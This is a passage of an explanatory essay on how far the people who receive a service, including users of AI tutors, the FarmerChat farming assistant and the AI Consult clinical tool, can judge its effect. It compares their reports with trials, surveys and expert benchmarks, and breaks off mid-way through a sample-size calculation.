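Students rate their teachers at the end of a course, before they know whether they learned enough for the next one. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for its core courses and gives everyone in a course the same exams. Professors whose students scored well in introductory courses tended to get high ratings, but those students tended to do worse in more advanced courses. The students could tell that they were doing well, but this was a poor guide to what they would be able to do a year later. The academy is unusual, and a professor who taught only for the exam might be harder to spot there than at a university where professors set their own exams.

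Bastani and colleagues found something similar with AI in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). In the autumn of 2023, almost 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes had an ordinary chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had a tutoring version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, and those with the tutor did 127% better.

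Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group. Students with the ordinary assistant didn't think they had learned less than others, and students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. If students had been asked to rate the ordinary assistant after each practice session, they would therefore have rated it favourably even though it was reducing what they learned.

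One might expect programmers to judge better, because they do similar work repeatedly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

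Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had worked both with and without AI during the trial, which gave them a better basis for comparison than a trainee or a tenant has. But nobody did the same task twice, and work that feels easier may also seem faster.

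The slowdown result is out of date. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a larger METR trial that began later in 2025. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without it. People's belief in the help can therefore make it harder to test, since those who believe in it most may refuse to go without it. The results don't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speed.

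### Courtesy, fear and a changed starting point

Recipients may answer honestly but find it too hard to tell what difference the help made. They may also know the answer and give a different one out of politeness. This courtesy bias is most likely when the helper, or someone who seems to represent the helper, asks the question.

The size of the bias from interviewing people where they received help depends on what the question is about. In *How Reliable Are Surveys of Client Satisfaction with Healthcare Services?* (2009), Glick compared interviews at clinics in Madagascar with interviews in people's homes. People were more positive at the clinic about subjective matters, such as how staff had treated them. There was little sign of this bias on more factual questions, such as the condition of the clinic's building and supplies.

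Wording can have a similar effect. Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in Patient Satisfaction Surveys*, asked more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to agree or disagree with statements about their care. When the statements were positive, such as that the staff were respectful, 95% of answers indicated satisfaction. When the researchers reversed the statements, 87% did, and on one question the difference reached 19 percentage points. The difference comes partly from a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out, and courtesy may have little to do with it. Either way, a clinic's reported satisfaction rate of 95% would reflect the wording of its survey as well as the quality of its care.

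People may also rate AI assistants generously out of politeness. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), students worked with a computer and then evaluated it. Their evaluations were kinder when they gave them on the same computer than when they used a different computer or a paper questionnaire. The experiment was small, and people have had about 25 years to get used to computers since then. But today's assistants talk much more like people, and many apps collect ratings in the same window as the conversation.

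Fear of losing aid is harder to measure, and can push answers either way. A family might praise a food programme to keep it going, or exaggerate its hunger to stay on the list. *The White-Man Effect* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015) found that people in 60 villages in Sierra Leone gave away 19% more money on average in a game when a white foreigner was present. But in villages that had received more aid, people gave less in front of the foreigner, and were more likely to think the game was a test of whether they qualified for aid. The study measured gifts, so it can't show how much survey answers would change, but it suggests that people adapt their behaviour to what they think an outsider is there to decide. People using an AI assistant rarely have that worry, unless the assistant is also handling their benefit claim.

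Recipients can also misremember how they were doing before they got help. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a three-week study skills class or a waiting list. The class did not improve students' grades, but those who took it reported more improvement than those who waited, mainly because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They seem to have assumed that the class had worked and adjusted their memories to fit. Ross later warned of "a conspiracy of ignorance" in which both the helper and the person helped believe in an improvement that never happened.

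Changed standards can also hide a real improvement. A student who learns what good writing looks like may give their own writing a lower mark than before. Patients who get used to an illness may instead rate the same tiredness as milder, much as people with adaptive preferences come to expect less. Schwartz and colleagues pooled studies of such shifts among patients in *The Clinical Significance of Adaptation to Changing Health* (2006) and found that they were generally small, though largest for fatigue. An evaluator can reduce the problem by recording people's answers before the help begins and asking about things with a fixed meaning, such as how many flights of stairs they can climb.

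### What recipients do report well

These problems are a reason to ask recipients about things they have observed, not to stop asking them. A tenant knows whether they sent the letter, whether the landlord replied and how much money came back. A refugee knows whether the clinic was open and whether the guard was rude. Recipients can answer these questions without working out what would have happened without the help, and providers often don't have the answers.

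Doctors, for example, miss many of their patients' symptoms. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio et al., 2015) compared reports from 1,090 cancer patients in three trials with their doctors' reports. Depending on the side effect, doctors failed to record 41% to 74% of the cases patients reported. Even when patients said they had a symptom "very much", doctors missed 13% to 50% of cases.

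In *Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Patients vs Clinicians* (2009), the oncologist Ethan Basch and colleagues followed 163 people with lung cancer. Patients' reports of their symptoms were more closely related to their day-to-day health, while clinicians' reports better predicted death and emergency visits. A hospital that relied on only one would therefore lose information.

Basch, Deal and colleagues then tested whether collecting patients' reports would improve care. *Symptom Monitoring With Patient-Reported Outcomes During Routine Cancer Treatment* (2016) describes a trial with 766 people receiving chemotherapy for advanced cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 325 to usual care, in which doctors and nurses asked about symptoms at appointments. The other 441 regularly used a computer to answer questions about 12 common symptoms, and nurses got an email alert when a symptom was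 severe or had worsened.

After six months, quality of life had improved for 34% of the monitored patients and 18% of the others. Over a year, 34% of monitored patients went to an emergency room, compared with 41% of the others. Basch and colleagues reported in 2017 that monitored patients also lived longer, with a median survival of 31.2 months against 26.0. A larger trial at 52 cancer practices also found better quality of life and symptom control, but its final results, published in 2025, showed no difference in survival. The evidence that monitoring helps patients feel better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps them live longer. The benefit also depended on nurses who read the alerts and could act on them.

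Patients in these trials reported how they were, and researchers estimated the effect of the monitoring by comparing them with other patients. The same method works for well-being. *A Firm of One's Own* (2023), a later report on the Nairobi trial, found that the income gains had disappeared, but that six years on, women offered the franchise programme reported higher well-being than those offered cash or nothing, which a study of income alone would have missed. Random assignment spares people from having to judge what difference the help made, which trainees and business owners did badly, but it doesn't remove courtesy bias, since people usually know whether they got the help.

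Surveys of recipients can also cover kinds of help that trials don't. In *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1995), the psychologist Martin Seligman defended a large survey of *Consumer Reports* readers who had sought help for their mental health. Trials usually test a fixed number of sessions that follow a manual, while the survey covered therapy as people received it in practice. Respondents reported doing better with psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers than with marriage counsellors. Marriage counsellors may be less skilled, or their clients may have problems that are harder to fix. Seligman concluded that the survey complements controlled trials and that researchers should combine the best features of both.

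## How organisations collect recipients' feedback, and a test on an AI assistant

Recipients can report many things that providers don't know, but what they say depends on who asks, how, and what was done with their last answer. Several organisations have developed ways to ask recipients regularly and act on the replies. In 2025 one of them surveyed Kenyan farmers who use an AI assistant called FarmerChat. The assistant's developer has also tested models against experts' answers, and researchers are running a randomised trial, so an evaluator can compare what users say with other evidence.

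### Keystone's five steps

Keystone Accountability's *Constituent Voice* (2013) describes a cycle for constituent feedback. The cycle draws on aid workers' efforts to involve local people in planning and on companies' customer surveys. Keystone runs feedback surveys for other organisations, so it has an interest in promoting the method, but it is frank about how feedback goes wrong. In its experience, the most common mistake is to collect the answers and do nothing more.

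The cycle starts with design, in which the organisation sets out how its work is supposed to help people and then tests questions on some of those who will answer them. The questions cover how much the service matters to people, how good it is, how the organisation treats them and what has changed for them as a result. A housing charity might ask tenants whether its advice was clear, whether its staff were fair and whether they are any closer to getting their deposits back. Some of Keystone's sample questions ask about perceived impact, such as whether a family has more income because of the organisation. Job trainees answered questions like that badly, and Keystone treats answers to such questions as evidence to combine with other measures.

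To collect feedback, an organisation may have a set of 15 to 25 questions, but it asks each person only three to five, at a moment when they are already using the service. An independent researcher runs a longer survey every 18 to 24 months. Keystone also advises organisations to tell people beforehand what the survey is for and when they will hear the results.

In the third step, analysis, the organisation compares groups of respondents and checks their answers against other records. Workers on one tree plantation gave the company high scores for satisfaction but low scores for fairness. When Keystone asked why, they said that they needed the job because there was hardly any other paid work, but that the company often treated them unfairly. The company's records also showed that its forests were most damaged near the villages with the most negative views.

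In the fourth step, which Keystone considers the most important, the organisation takes the results back to the people who answered, asks what they think the results mean, and discusses what it can and can't change. At an American anti-poverty organisation, women gave lower scores than men, although its records suggested that both benefited equally. An early guess was that women had more childcare and so found the help less adequate. Conversations with clients suggested instead that the men were raising their scores to impress the volunteers who helped them. The organisation would respond to the first explanation by helping with childcare, and to the second by changing how it runs the survey.

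The last step is to make changes and use the next short surveys to see whether the changes helped. Keystone reports that arson on the plantation fell significantly after the company dealt with specific grievances. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed.

Keystone tested for courtesy bias by running the same household survey twice in 12 Tanzanian villages, with randomly chosen respondents. A company's staff conducted one survey and Keystone the other, and both promised anonymity. On questions that invited politeness, such as whether the company was fair, the company's staff got answers that were 30% more positive. On factual questions, such as which benefits people had received, the two sets of answers were indistinguishable. Glick found a similar difference between interviews at clinics and in homes in Madagascar.

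Keystone therefore prefers to begin with anonymous surveys, ideally run by outsiders. Once people trust the organisation, it can ask for names and match each person's answers with what happens to them later. Trends are then harder to interpret, because if people become more candid as their trust grows, scores may fall while the service is improving.

### Charity surveys, phone interviews and complaint lines

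The Fund for Shared Insight, a group of American foundations, started Listen4Good in 2016 to help nonprofits survey their own clients. Coaches take staff through a cycle much like Keystone's, from writing a short questionnaire to telling clients what will change. The nonprofits all ask some of the same standard questions, so a food bank can compare its scores with those of other organisations.

Staff usually run these surveys themselves, so courtesy bias is a bigger danger than with an outside interviewer. Anonymity reduces it, but less so if clients fill in the form at the desk where they collect their food. The surveys also mostly reach people who still use the service, so they tend to miss those who left after a bad experience.

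60 Decibels, a company that grew out of the investment fund Acumen, interviews the customers of businesses and charities by phone in local languages. Its interviewers don't deliver the service, which should make people more candid, but respondents know which service they are discussing and may hope that praise will keep it going. The company asks similar questions about many services and publishes benchmarks. If people are about equally polite about every service, comparing a service's score with the benchmark is more informative than the score alone. Phone surveys leave out people who have no phone, aren't on the client's contact list or don't pick up.

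A complaint line relies on recipients to call. Courtesy matters less here because most callers have already decided to object, but fear matters more, especially if the person answering works for the agency they depend on. A line also misses people who don't know the number and people who don't expect a reply, an understandable expectation given how many complaints went unanswered in the Grand Bargain surveys.

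The number of calls also doesn't show how common a problem is. Fifty complaints in a month might mean that the service is bad or that the agency's posters have publicised the line well. But a line can pick up rare, serious problems that a survey might miss. If staff have demanded a bribe from one recipient in 1,000, a random survey of 450 people has a 64% chance of including none of the victims.

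### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Keystone reports that students' feedback correlates with their later test scores and that farmers' feedback predicts their crop yields, but it gives no figures. Even a strong correlation would not show that collecting feedback and acting on it improves results. An evaluator needs a trial to show that, and researchers have run two large ones on similar programmes in Uganda.

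The economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson describe a feedback programme for rural health centres in *Power to the People* (2009). They studied 50 centres and chose half at random for the programme. Researchers surveyed local households and the centres, and turned the findings into report cards. Residents discussed their centre's card at village meetings and staff discussed it separately, then the two groups met and agreed on a plan. They met again six months later to check progress. After a year, people in these communities were using outpatient care about 20% more than in the comparison group, and about a third fewer children under five were dying.

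If a few meetings could reliably have that effect, feedback would be one of the cheapest ways to save children's lives. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (2017) that the gains lasted. A cheaper version that encouraged people to take part but didn't tell them how staff were performing had no effect on care or health. So the gains seem to have depended on the report cards, not just the meetings.

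Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a similar programme at 376 health centres (*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, 2019). The programme modestly improved the quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction. But people didn't use the centres more, and the researchers found no effect on child deaths or other measures of health. They also found no evidence that residents put more pressure on staff, which was how the programme was supposed to work.

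The second trial covered more than seven times as many health centres, so chance is less likely to have distorted its results, and the first trial may have overestimated the effect. The effect may also have shrunk, since child mortality in Uganda fell steeply in the decade between the two programmes and report cards may achieve less where care is already better. An organisation considering such a programme today should give more weight to the larger and more recent trial, which suggests that feedback can improve a service without making people measurably healthier. A clinic that tracked only satisfaction would have seen its scores rise and might have assumed that its patients' health was improving too.

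People who hear feedback can also change only what they control. Nurses who learn that patients are waiting too long can start work on time, but can't hand out medicine that the government hasn't delivered. An AI company has more power over its product than a nurse has over a clinic, so it may be able to do more about complaints.

### What 450 farmers thought of FarmerChat

FarmerChat comes from the nonprofit Digital Green. Farmers ask it about crops, livestock, pests and the weather by text, voice or photograph. It serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a Center for Global Development post co-written by Digital Green's chief executive.

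For 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers phoned people chosen at random from a list of 7,131 Kenyan users and completed 450 interviews in July and August 2025. Among other questions, they asked people how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend FarmerChat to other farmers, friends or family. 60 Decibels used the answers to calculate a Net Promoter Score, a measure that the business consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. People who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, 7 or 8 as passives, and 6 or less as detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to 100.

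Among the farmers, 67% were promoters, 29% were passives and 4% were detractors, which gives a score of 67 − 4 = 63. The benchmark for 48 agricultural information services in East Africa is 35.

Keystone says that counting a six as a bad mark corrects for courtesy bias, because it finds that people who give middling scores are usually less satisfied than they let on. But this doesn't correct for people who are polite enough to give a nine. The score also discards information. A service with 81% promoters and 18% detractors would score 63 too, despite disappointing nearly one user in five. Companies value the score as a predictor of growth, but Keiningham and colleagues' *A Longitudinal Examination of Net Promoter and Firm Revenue Growth* (2007) found that it predicted growth no better than an older satisfaction index.

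Women gave FarmerChat a score of 75, and men gave it 57. Women were also much more likely to have first heard of it through Digital Green's training sessions (42% against 15%). Training may have helped them get more out of the app, and it may also have led them to rate it more generously because they had met the organisation's staff.

The answers about impact were even more favourable. 68% of respondents said their way of farming had very much improved because of FarmerChat, and another 28% said it had slightly improved. 78% said the app's advice had made their latest season much better. To answer either question, respondents had to make the kind of comparison that the job trainees made badly.

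60 Decibels also classed 61% of the farmers as "meaningful users", compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27%, and describes meaningful use as a predictor of impact. To qualify, a farmer had to give a nine or ten when asked about recommending the app, and say that it met most or all of their needs and had made the season much better. The measure therefore combines satisfaction and perceived impact, and does not include how much farmers used FarmerChat.

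### Checking what farmers did against what the app advised

The most original part of the survey asked about specific exchanges with FarmerChat rather than general impressions. Digital Green gave 60 Decibels each user's last three questions to the app, along with the app's answers. Interviewers mentioned the subject of a question and asked whether the farmer remembered asking about it. If so, they asked what the farmer had done as a result. Interviewers couldn't see the app's answers, so they couldn't hint at them. Analysts then compared the app's recommendations with what each farmer reported doing.

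Of the 450 farmers interviewed, 432 (96%) remembered at least one question. According to the report, 66% acted or made a decision because of the answer. The summary presents this as a share of all 450 farmers, but the detailed results use the 432 who remembered a question, which would make it about 63% of everyone interviewed. Of all 450 farmers, 49% reported something that at least partly matched the advice.

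Among the farmers who acted, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% partly and 20% not at all. Only about a quarter of all the farmers interviewed, then, reported following the app's advice completely. A partial match could be quite loose. One farmer had bought a supplement for their chickens but had not given them the herbs, greens or probiotics that FarmerChat also recommended. Some "actions" were not changes on the farm, since 23% had only learned something, such as a market price or a weather forecast.

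This is better evidence than answers to a general question about whether the app helped. Recipients report specific, recent events fairly well, and the details can show when they have credited the app by mistake. A farmer who had asked how many meals a dairy cow needs reported increasing its feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, adding young maize plants, and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. The answer printed in the report recommended two or three balanced meals a day and suggested hay, silage, dairy meal and Napier grass. It did not mention increasing the total or feeding the cow maize plants. The farmer may have got these ideas from another conversation with FarmerChat, or from a neighbour.

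But an action can match the advice without being caused by it. Another farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening. FarmerChat replied that either would do, and the farmer sprayed in the morning. Spraying in the evening would also have counted as following the advice.

60 Decibels could estimate how often this happens by comparing each farmer's actions with the advice FarmerChat gave to someone else who asked about the same subject. If farmers match the other person's advice almost as often as their own, most of the matches reflect ordinary good farming. Visiting a few farms would also help, since the only evidence so far that anyone acted on the advice is the farmers' own reports.

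Digital Green's own in-app survey found that 60% of active Kenyan users were applying its advice. When 60 Decibels asked a similar question by phone, 70% said they had applied some of the advice in the previous 30 days. If outsiders always got more candid answers, the phone figure should have been lower. The two surveys may have reached different users, but some people may also find it easier to tell an app than a person on the phone that they haven't used the advice.

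### The people who did not answer

The 450 farmers were 19% of those 60 Decibels tried to interview, so it approached about 2,370 people. The report gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which covers only the chance variation in a random sample and not nonresponse, the loss of information when people who were asked do not answer.

One way to see how much nonresponse could matter is to work out the most extreme results it allows, which the economist Charles Manski has long urged researchers to report. Suppose first that none of the people who didn't answer would have said that their farming had improved. Then the true share is the response rate multiplied by the share among respondents:

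0.19 × 96% = 18%

Now suppose that all of them would have said it had improved. They make up 81% of the people approached, so the true share is:

18% + 81% = 99%

Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that between 18% and 99% of the people approached would have reported better farming. Interviewing more people would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them answered. The same calculation puts the Net Promoter Score between −69 and 93. Keystone mentions that some companies count everyone who doesn't respond as a detractor. Under that rule, FarmerChat's score of 63 becomes −69.

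Neither extreme is likely. Many people will have missed the call because they were working or had changed their number, which has little to do with their opinion of FarmerChat. But the average interview took 40 minutes, and a farmer who tried the app once and forgot about it has little reason to talk about it for that long, so the true share is probably below 96%. If half of those who didn't answer would have reported an improvement, the share would be 59%.

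Digital Green has records of how every user behaves in the app, so it could compare the people who answered its phone survey with those who didn't, without making more calls. If the people who answered had asked FarmerChat 30 questions each and the others had asked two, the survey would be a poor guide to the others' opinions. It would be more believable if both groups had used FarmerChat about equally. AI companies keep similar records and could make the same check.

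Those who answered were more educated than typical farmers. Just over half had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 13% had no more than primary education. 60 Decibels concludes that FarmerChat isn't reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. The list contained only people who had already used the app, and fewer than half of Kenyan women have a smartphone. Educated users may also have been more willing to give an interview.

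A larger survey shows the same pattern. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five farming assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including FarmerChat. 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 of their users, who gave an average Net Promoter Score of 60. About 30% had a degree or similar qualification, a higher share than among small farmers in general. A third found some of the information hard to understand, and those with less education were more likely to. The people these surveys miss may therefore be the ones the assistants serve worst.

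### Experts' answers and a trial in 600 villages

Farmers can judge whether an answer was easy to follow, but not always whether it left something out. In the Kenyan survey, 94% said FarmerChat had answered their questions completely. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested completeness differently. At Digital Green, they had agricultural experts review and correct answers to 11,966 questions from farmers, then split each corrected answer into about nine separate facts, such as how much fertiliser to apply and when. They measured completeness by recall, the share of these facts that a model's own answer contains.

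GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had a recall of 26%, or between two and three facts out of nine. After the researchers trained it on the experts' facts, its recall rose to 50%. Four agronomists also compared answers to 308 questions without knowing which version had written them, and preferred the trained model 66% of the time. However, the training also reduced the share of the model's statements that matched an expert fact from 64% to 53%. Results were much better for irrigation than for when to harvest vegetables.

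The 94% and the 50% describe different answers. The benchmark used questions from Bihar, where crops, pests and approved pesticides differ from Kenya's, and it tested trained models without the document search that FarmerChat has used in practice. Newer models may also do better. But both figures could be right even for the same answers, because a farmer who gets five useful facts has no way of noticing that four others are missing. The tenant who was delighted with a letter likewise had no way of noticing that it left out the penalty claim.

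The experts may also want an answer to include more facts than the farmer needs. Of the Kenyan farmers who found some of the information hard to understand, 22% said there was too much of it, and one complained about having to read a long answer to a specific question about cattle. An answer with all nine facts would get full marks for recall, but the farmer might not read it. A recall score also can't show which of the missing facts would have affected the harvest.

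A trial could show whether the advice improves farming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about 3,000 participants. Researchers randomly assigned 150 villages to each of four groups: help installing and using FarmerChat, a short video about a local farmer meant to raise people's aspirations, both, or neither. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice services, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. The team will also measure production, income and food security.

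The trial runs until March 2027, and the researchers have not yet published results. Until they do, nobody knows how much of the improvement that 96% of the Kenyan farmers reported would have happened without FarmerChat. A second trial, in Ethiopia, will run until January 2028, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026).

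The Kenyan trial could still underestimate the app's effect if its advice also helps farmers in the comparison group. In the phone survey, 79% of users said they had shared the app's advice with others in the previous 30 days. The researchers randomised whole villages to limit this problem, but advice can still reach the next village. If the team measures farming practices by asking farmers about them, those who received the app may also exaggerate how well they followed its advice, a problem that weighing the harvest would avoid.

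The researchers have since added a test of feedback itself. An April 2026 amendment in the AEA RCT Registry divides the 300 villages with FarmerChat into three groups of 100. In the first group, users meet to share their experiences and give Digital Green feedback. In the second, Digital Green introduces more villagers to the app. The third gets nothing extra.

This is a rare chance to see whether asking an AI assistant's users for their views makes them better off. But the sessions also let farmers swap tips, so any benefit might come from those tips instead of from the feedback. And if Digital Green uses the feedback to improve the app for everyone, farmers in all 300 villages will benefit, but the comparison won't show it because it can detect only what the sessions do for the villages that hold them.

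### The playbook's four levels

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (April 2026) offers a way to organise such different kinds of evidence. It turns the four levels of testing described by Abrol, Chia and colleagues into working instructions and sets out the minimum an organisation should do at each level. Thirty experts in computing, economics and development helped to write it, including Digital Green's chief technology officer.

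| Level and question | Minimum evaluation | Evidence on FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model: does the system perform as intended? | Two or three standards, with at least one measure of safety; ideal responses for 30 to 50 typical exchanges; a pass mark; expert review | Recall rose from 26% to 50% in the Bihar benchmark |
| 2. Product: do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use; conversations with users; a randomised test of possible improvements | Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
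| 3. User: does it change what people think, feel and do? | A record of behaviour together with a short self-report; an early warning of harm; a check against real outcomes | 49% of those interviewed reported an action that at least partly matched the advice |
| 4. Impact: does it improve people's lives? | A comparison group; a large enough sample; one fixed version or a small number of versions; a record of costs | Trials in Kenya and Ethiopia, with no results yet |

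Evidence from the lower levels can be ambiguous. FarmerChat users who looked at its visual stories had longer sessions, but the Center for Global Development points out that they may have been confused rather than interested.

Recipients' reports belong mainly at the third level, although the playbook also recommends interviewing users when choosing the ideal exchanges for the first level. The survey of Kenyan farmers meets most of the third level's requirements because it combines self-reports with records from the app. It is weaker at detecting harm, because although farmers could say that their farming had got worse, someone who wasted money on the wrong fertiliser might blame the weather. To catch such cases, Digital Green could ask agronomists to review the advice given to the farmers with the worst harvests.

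The playbook warns that no single measure from the lower levels reliably predicts long-term results. It suggests combining several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the final outcome from earlier measures. For example, researchers could use existing data to work out how farmers' knowledge and practices predict their later income, then apply that formula to a new group whose income they don't yet know. The index is accurate only if the assistant affects income through knowledge and practices, and if these still predict income as they did in the earlier data. If FarmerChat persuaded farmers to adopt a recommended practice that failed in local soil, the index would predict higher income when income had fallen.

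The Center for Global Development says that survey results like FarmerChat's are "no substitute" for a randomised trial but can help justify paying for one. Feedback is useful because the developer can change the assistant as soon as users complain, but a trial is easiest to interpret if the assistant stays the same throughout. The playbook's compromise is to allow a few versions and record which one each person used. If the developer replaces the model halfway through a trial lasting two farming seasons, the researchers may end up with an accurate estimate for an assistant that no longer exists.

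## An AI tool that raters approved and patients did not notice

The FarmerChat trials are still running, but researchers have finished a randomised trial of another AI tool in Kenya. AI Consult checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and often no specialist to consult. The officer uses the tool, and the patient receives the resulting care.

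As the officer types up a visit, the clinic's software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The officer then sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has advice, or a red pop-up if it finds something serious. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a child whom an officer had diagnosed with tonsillitis. The officer added anaemia to the diagnosis after a red alert flagged it in the child's blood test.

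### What raters and clinicians thought

For the first study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the two lowest scores as errors. After a month to get used to AI Consult, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

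OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters, but blinding made it hard for the raters to favour the tool deliberately. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would usually hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A preference for fuller notes shared by the raters is a more serious worry, because they saw only the records.

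Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the visits. They found 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, so its users may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. On most types of error, the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. A clinic that chose its judges by their agreement with physicians could therefore have chosen these models and overestimated the benefit.

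Thirty-six clinicians who had the tool answered a survey, and 21 did not. All 36 said the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% said it did so substantially. Users also gave a thumbs-up to 95% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

In the first month, however, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then coached the AI Consult users and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and their rate fell to 20%. The alert records are better evidence than the survey that the tool changed clinicians' decisions.

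### Whether patients felt better

Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they felt no better or had got worse, compared with 4.3% of the others. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.234), so the calls provide little evidence of a benefit.

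Only 39% of patients answered, and those who were still ill may have answered at a different rate from those who had recovered. The test also treats every patient as independent, although patients who see the same clinician tend to get similar care. Accounting for this would probably weaken the evidence further.

The calls also asked whether patients had sought care elsewhere. When a rater thought the clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients had gone elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a clinic that used these answers to measure quality would reward its staff for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. But patients who got an unnecessary antibiotic may also have been less ill to begin with. The researchers looked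 for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs testing elsewhere.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June, reports a larger effort to find out what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

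The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and kept calling those who didn't answer. They lost touch with about 1% of patients, whereas Penda's routine calls had missed 61%. Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported events were treatment failures, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

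In the final analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

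The adjustment may have reversed the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not significant. A reader could miss that, before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the tool than without it.

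Patients knew from the consent form that clinicians might use an AI tool, but they had no direct way to notice AI Consult because they couldn't see the screen and didn't know which group their officer was in. They didn't seem to notice any difference in their care either. In interviews with 826 patients on the day of the visit, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. The odds of high satisfaction were almost identical, although the interval (30% lower to 49% higher) doesn't rule out a moderate difference. These patients didn't yet know whether the treatment would work, so their answers aren't evidence of how well they recovered.

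### How many patients it would take

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. It provides fairly good evidence that AI Consult did not halve the failure rate, because a halving lies just outside the 95% interval. It provides much less evidence about smaller benefits.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

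Here p is the failure rate and d is the difference the trial should detect. The 16 comes from two conventions: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, p is 0.02 and d is 0.002:

n ≈ 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² = 78,400
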